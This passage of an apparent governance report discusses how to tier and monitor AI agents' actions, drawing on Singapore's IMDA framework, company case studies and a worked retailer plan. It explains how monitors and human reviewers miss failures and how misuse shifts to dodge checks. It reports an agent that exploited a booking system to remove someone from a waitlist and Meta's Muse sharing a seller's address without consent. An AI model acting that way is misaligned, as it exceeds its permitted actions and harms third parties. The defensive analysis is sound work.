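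The response to an alert should also match the risk. Staff can review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time, while a more serious alert may pause the agent until a person has assessed it. For a catastrophic failure, IMDA suggests shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. It also recommends refusing an action when nobody is available to approve it, so at the retailer, a large refund requested at 3 a.m. would wait until morning.

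IMDA's advice to make sure that nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures is harder to follow, because it may conflict with the GDPR's limits on keeping personal data. The retailer could remove the customer's details or replace them with codes before locking such a record, but it would lose some evidence.

Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced the first version of the framework on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and a June update added a case study from the drug company MSD. The new version lists logging and monitoring among the core components of an agent. It also adds system complexity and outside suppliers to the risk factors, and gives new advice on reviewing changes and on checking whether human reviewers are still paying attention.

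Further changes are likely. In October, ministers said they were reviewing how to strengthen Singapore's frameworks for more autonomous agents (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The same week, the country's central bank issued AI guidelines that financial firms are to apply in proportion to risk from October 2027 (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*).

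The advice on reviewers matters most for the top tier, where people approve individual actions. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they decide. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

Planting bad requests gives a clearer answer. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test with planted commands, people blocked about 17 per cent of them early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. A company that sends everything slightly risky to a person may therefore get less protection than one that sends only a few things. The retailer could mix invented fraud cases into its reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

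### Companies' own tiers

Dayos, which sells office automation software, describes its tiers in a case study in IMDA's framework. Its agent handles all the company's internal IT requests. Before launch, staff scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do | Human review |
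|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms | A reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, corrections to accounts data | Diagnose and propose a fix | An engineer approves each fix |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing | People do the work |

The bottom tier looks too lenient. Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but an impostor who gets into a colleague's account can copy files before anyone reverses the change. Asking the user to confirm offers no protection if the user is the impostor, and an audit might come two weeks later. These requests belong in a higher tier unless the agent reliably verifies who is asking.

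Coding tools sort actions in a similar way but differ in which actions need approval. Tencent's CodeBuddy can read files without approval, but needs it to edit a file, run a command or fetch a web page. Approval for edits lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy requires approval again, even if the user has already approved that kind of command.

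In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses a classifier to check commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The classifier does not check edits to files inside the project, because developers can review and reverse those through version control. When auto mode starts, it drops any broad permissions that users set earlier, since these would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Fixed rules that forbid an action or require approval still apply before the classifier runs.

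In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he relies on the automatic check for most work. When a session can change live infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and verifies each tool call himself. He decides by weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, which is partly a personal judgement, so a colleague might draw the line elsewhere. Gusto also uses a proxy to inspect calls to outside tools.

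MSD, which has 75,000 employees, assigns its AI agents to five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may need a technical review and testing. When the case study appeared in June, MSD was still building automatic enforcement at its gateway and wanted it in place before allowing the most autonomous agents. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's system.

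Stability Solutions, a much smaller company than the retailer, has 26 internal agents with wide access to company information and one agent that answers questions from outsiders. Employees vet outsiders' messages before that agent receives them. The retailer couldn't do this because it has about 12 new sessions a second.

These companies describe their rules but don't report how many harmful actions their tiers caught or missed. Several also sell the product they describe, and the Gusto account comes from the website of Gusto's supplier. The accounts are good evidence that companies use tiers, but they barely help show that the tiers are in the right places.

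### The retailer's plan

The retailer should first ask whether it can limit what a tool can do instead of monitoring it. IMDA prefers fixed limits in the system to instructions that a model may not follow, and recommends more monitoring where limits are unreliable. For example, if the email tool can send only to the address on the customer's account, the agent cannot email a stranger, so the tool needs less monitoring.

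The plan below includes such limits. Its retention periods are illustrative, and the retailer would have to adjust them to each country's law.

| Part of the system | Tier | Monitoring point and check | Timing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: customers' messages | Low | User input: a fast classifier scores each message for known attacks | Asynchronous, but finished before any refund | Text for 30 days |
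| Order lookup | Middle | Tool: return only the signed-in customer's orders | Synchronous | Order number and result of the check for 90 days |
| Web page reader | Middle | Tool call: allow only the exact address the customer pasted. Tool response: scan for prompt injections | Synchronous | Page and result of the scan for 90 days |
| Refund | High | Tool call: check the order's owner and the amount, then have a judge read the conversation. A person approves anything above $100 | Synchronous | Whole conversation for 180 days |
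| Email | High without the limit on recipients, middle with it | Tool call: allow only the customer's own address, and hold any email that mentions another customer's order | Synchronous | Copy of the email for 180 days |
| Responses: final replies | Middle | Final response: compare order numbers and addresses with the customer's account | Synchronous | Text for 30 days |

A customer's prompt does nothing by itself, and other checks come before any payment. But if the prompt's score suggests an attack, the harness can send even a $40 refund later in the session to a person for review. Keeping the text for thirty days covers most investigations without building up a year of complaints and medical details.

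For order lookups, a fixed rule costs almost nothing and prevents the agent from retrieving a stranger's address. A log of order numbers lets staff notice unusual patterns over several months. The log doesn't need to include addresses, which are already in the order database.

**Web pages.** The rule on addresses stops a manipulated agent from composing an address that contains customer data. The scan has to finish before the model processes the page. Keeping a copy of the page matters because the owner may change or delete the original, and the copy will seldom contain much about the retailer's customers.

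The retailer checks refunds most closely because money leaves the company. A customer will hardly notice if a refund takes ten more minutes, so the retailer can use a slower and better check than it could on a chat reply. Keeping records for six months would be reasonable if nearly all disputes reach the retailer within that time.

Staff can't recall an email or a chat reply once a customer has read it. The remaining risk is that the right customer receives somebody else's details, perhaps through a software fault. The check on replies is only a backstop, since it would miss an answer like "The second one", which discloses an address without stating it. The retailer keeps emails longer because they may be its only record of what it sent outside the chat.

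The plan also includes a random 1 per cent of the 980,000 sessions without a refund. The judge reads these 9,800 sessions afterwards, whatever their tier.

Suppose 300 refunds a day exceed $100, and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else it reads. Staff would then review about 300 large refunds, plus 200 smaller refunds and 100 sampled sessions that the judge wrongly flagged, not counting any emails the rule holds. At five minutes each, these 600 cases would occupy seven reviewers for a day. If the judge read all 1 million sessions, the false alarms would occupy 44 reviewers even if they only skimmed each one. Running the judge would cost between $30 and $300 a day, compared with $1,000 to $10,000 if it read everything.

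### Harms that nobody rated

A rating can only reflect harms that people have thought of, and those are mostly harms that have already happened. Fiddler AI's *How to Discover Hidden Failure Patterns in Your AI Agent's Production Traffic* warns companies that they end up "best instrumented for the failures you already understand". Fiddler AI sells monitoring software, but the warning is sound.

*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Partnership on AI lists scheduling among its low-stakes tasks, and IMDA uses a meeting-scheduling agent as an example of reversible action. Most raters would probably have put the gym booking in the lowest risk tier too.

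A random sample from every tier is the standard remedy, and the retailer's 1 per cent serves this purpose. It works because even a sample this small picks up a common fault, such as a misquoted returns deadline, whether or not anybody had rated it as risky.

Fiddler AI objects that random sampling is likely to discard rare failures. That is a good reason not to rely on a random log alone, but the retailer uses its random sample to supplement a targeted log.

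### Misuse that moves

Tiers also give attackers a reason to change their methods. Once fraudsters discover that a person reviews refunds above $100, they can ask for $90. They may also avoid refunds and use the agent for something the retailer hardly monitors. Random sampling helps here too, because fraudsters can't predict which sessions will be selected, but it helps much less than one might hope.

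Suppose eight of the ten harmful sessions a day no longer involve refunds. Staff who read 200 random sessions a day from the other 980,000 would find a harmful one about every 20 months. The judge would do better if it catches 90 per cent of harmful sessions, because its 1 per cent sample would then produce one true alert every two weeks. But that alert would be among about 1,400 false ones, and a reviewer might still dismiss it.

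The retailer therefore needs an automatic check that uses little computing power and runs on every session, including those in the lowest tier. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) offers some evidence that this is possible. It describes monitors that use measurements of each step instead of having a language model read the text. They take microseconds to run and learn only from healthy runs, so nobody has to list the possible failures first. On 2,823 agent runs, the best monitor detected 71 per cent of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5 per cent.

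At the retailer, 5 per cent would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day, far too many for people to read. The judge could read those sessions for $50 to $500 a day and pass only the worst to people. But the study covered failures such as endless loops, repeated tool errors and fabricated results, and a successful fraud may show none of these.

Fixed limits work better against misuse that keeps changing, because they don't depend on recognising it. If the order lookup blocks every request for another customer's order, a fraudster can't get one by changing their story.

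### Harmless steps that add up

A tier applies to one action, but a series of low-tier actions can do serious harm. Chee reports that Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged for the buyer to come, without the seller's knowledge. Sharing a collection address and agreeing on a time are both normal parts of a sale, but doing both without the seller's consent caused harm.

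A check has to cover the whole task to catch a harmful series of steps. It should run before the first irreversible step, since a review at the end would come after the buyer had the address. This is why the judge in the retailer's plan reads the conversation before each refund. The plan checks emails only against fixed rules, so a harmful series that ended in an email could still get through.

The evidence for whole-task review is mixed. The best monitor in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* was good at recognising attacks that were split into parts, but AgentDoG 1.5 missed most of the leaks in one test set.

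People may also judge whole plans better than single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. They may reject many plans because they want something done differently, not because the plans are dangerous. Still, the rejection rate suggests that they read plans and think about them. An agent that issues refunds in bulk could show staff the full list of refunds before paying any.

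To detect harm spread over several sessions or accounts, the retailer needs counts for each customer and each delivery address, such as refunds in the past month. The plan keeps refund records for 180 days, which is long enough for these counts, but it keeps ordinary text for only 30 days, which would limit any investigation of how a slow fraud began.

### Tiers that go out of date

Adding a tool can make an existing tool's risk rating wrong. Suppose the retailer gives its agent a fifth tool, which changes the email address on a customer's account. Staff might rate it as low risk because anyone can change the address back, and miss its effect on the email tool. The plan put email in the middle tier only because the agent could email no one but the account holder. With the new tool, a fraudster who gets into a customer's account could ask the agent to change the address and then email the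 order history to the new one.

Staff therefore have to rate the new tool and re-rate the combinations. Four tools make 12 ordered pairs in which one tool's result can affect the use of another, and a fifth tool adds eight more. Tracing where untrusted data can go helps narrow these down.

IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which events trigger a new review. Its examples include a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business, unusual behaviour and a new legal requirement. Small changes, such as refining a prompt, may get a lighter review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one.

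The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, though. A minor edit to the retailer's refund policy could make the agent slightly more generous, and within a month the extra refunds could cost $120,000 a day. In the failure that Paul and Nandy describe, a routine scheduled job led to nine days of bad answers. Even a lighter review should therefore include watching the daily totals for some weeks after the change.

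Organisations can also add capabilities slowly enough for the monitoring to keep up. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents for its own employees only, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase it began building central logging and controls for outside tools, and then started extending access to other agencies. GovTech's account doesn't include a comparison with a faster rollout, so readers can't tell how many failures the caution prevented.

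No published study appears to measure how much harm re-rating prevents. The case for it is that failures have followed changes, and that nothing warns staff when they forget to update a rating. The retailer could make forgetting harder by giving each rating an expiry date, perhaps after six months, and having its gateway refuse any tool without a current rating. A new tool would then not work until somebody had assessed it. The gateway would not detect a new model or an edited refund policy, so the people who make those changes would still have to report them.
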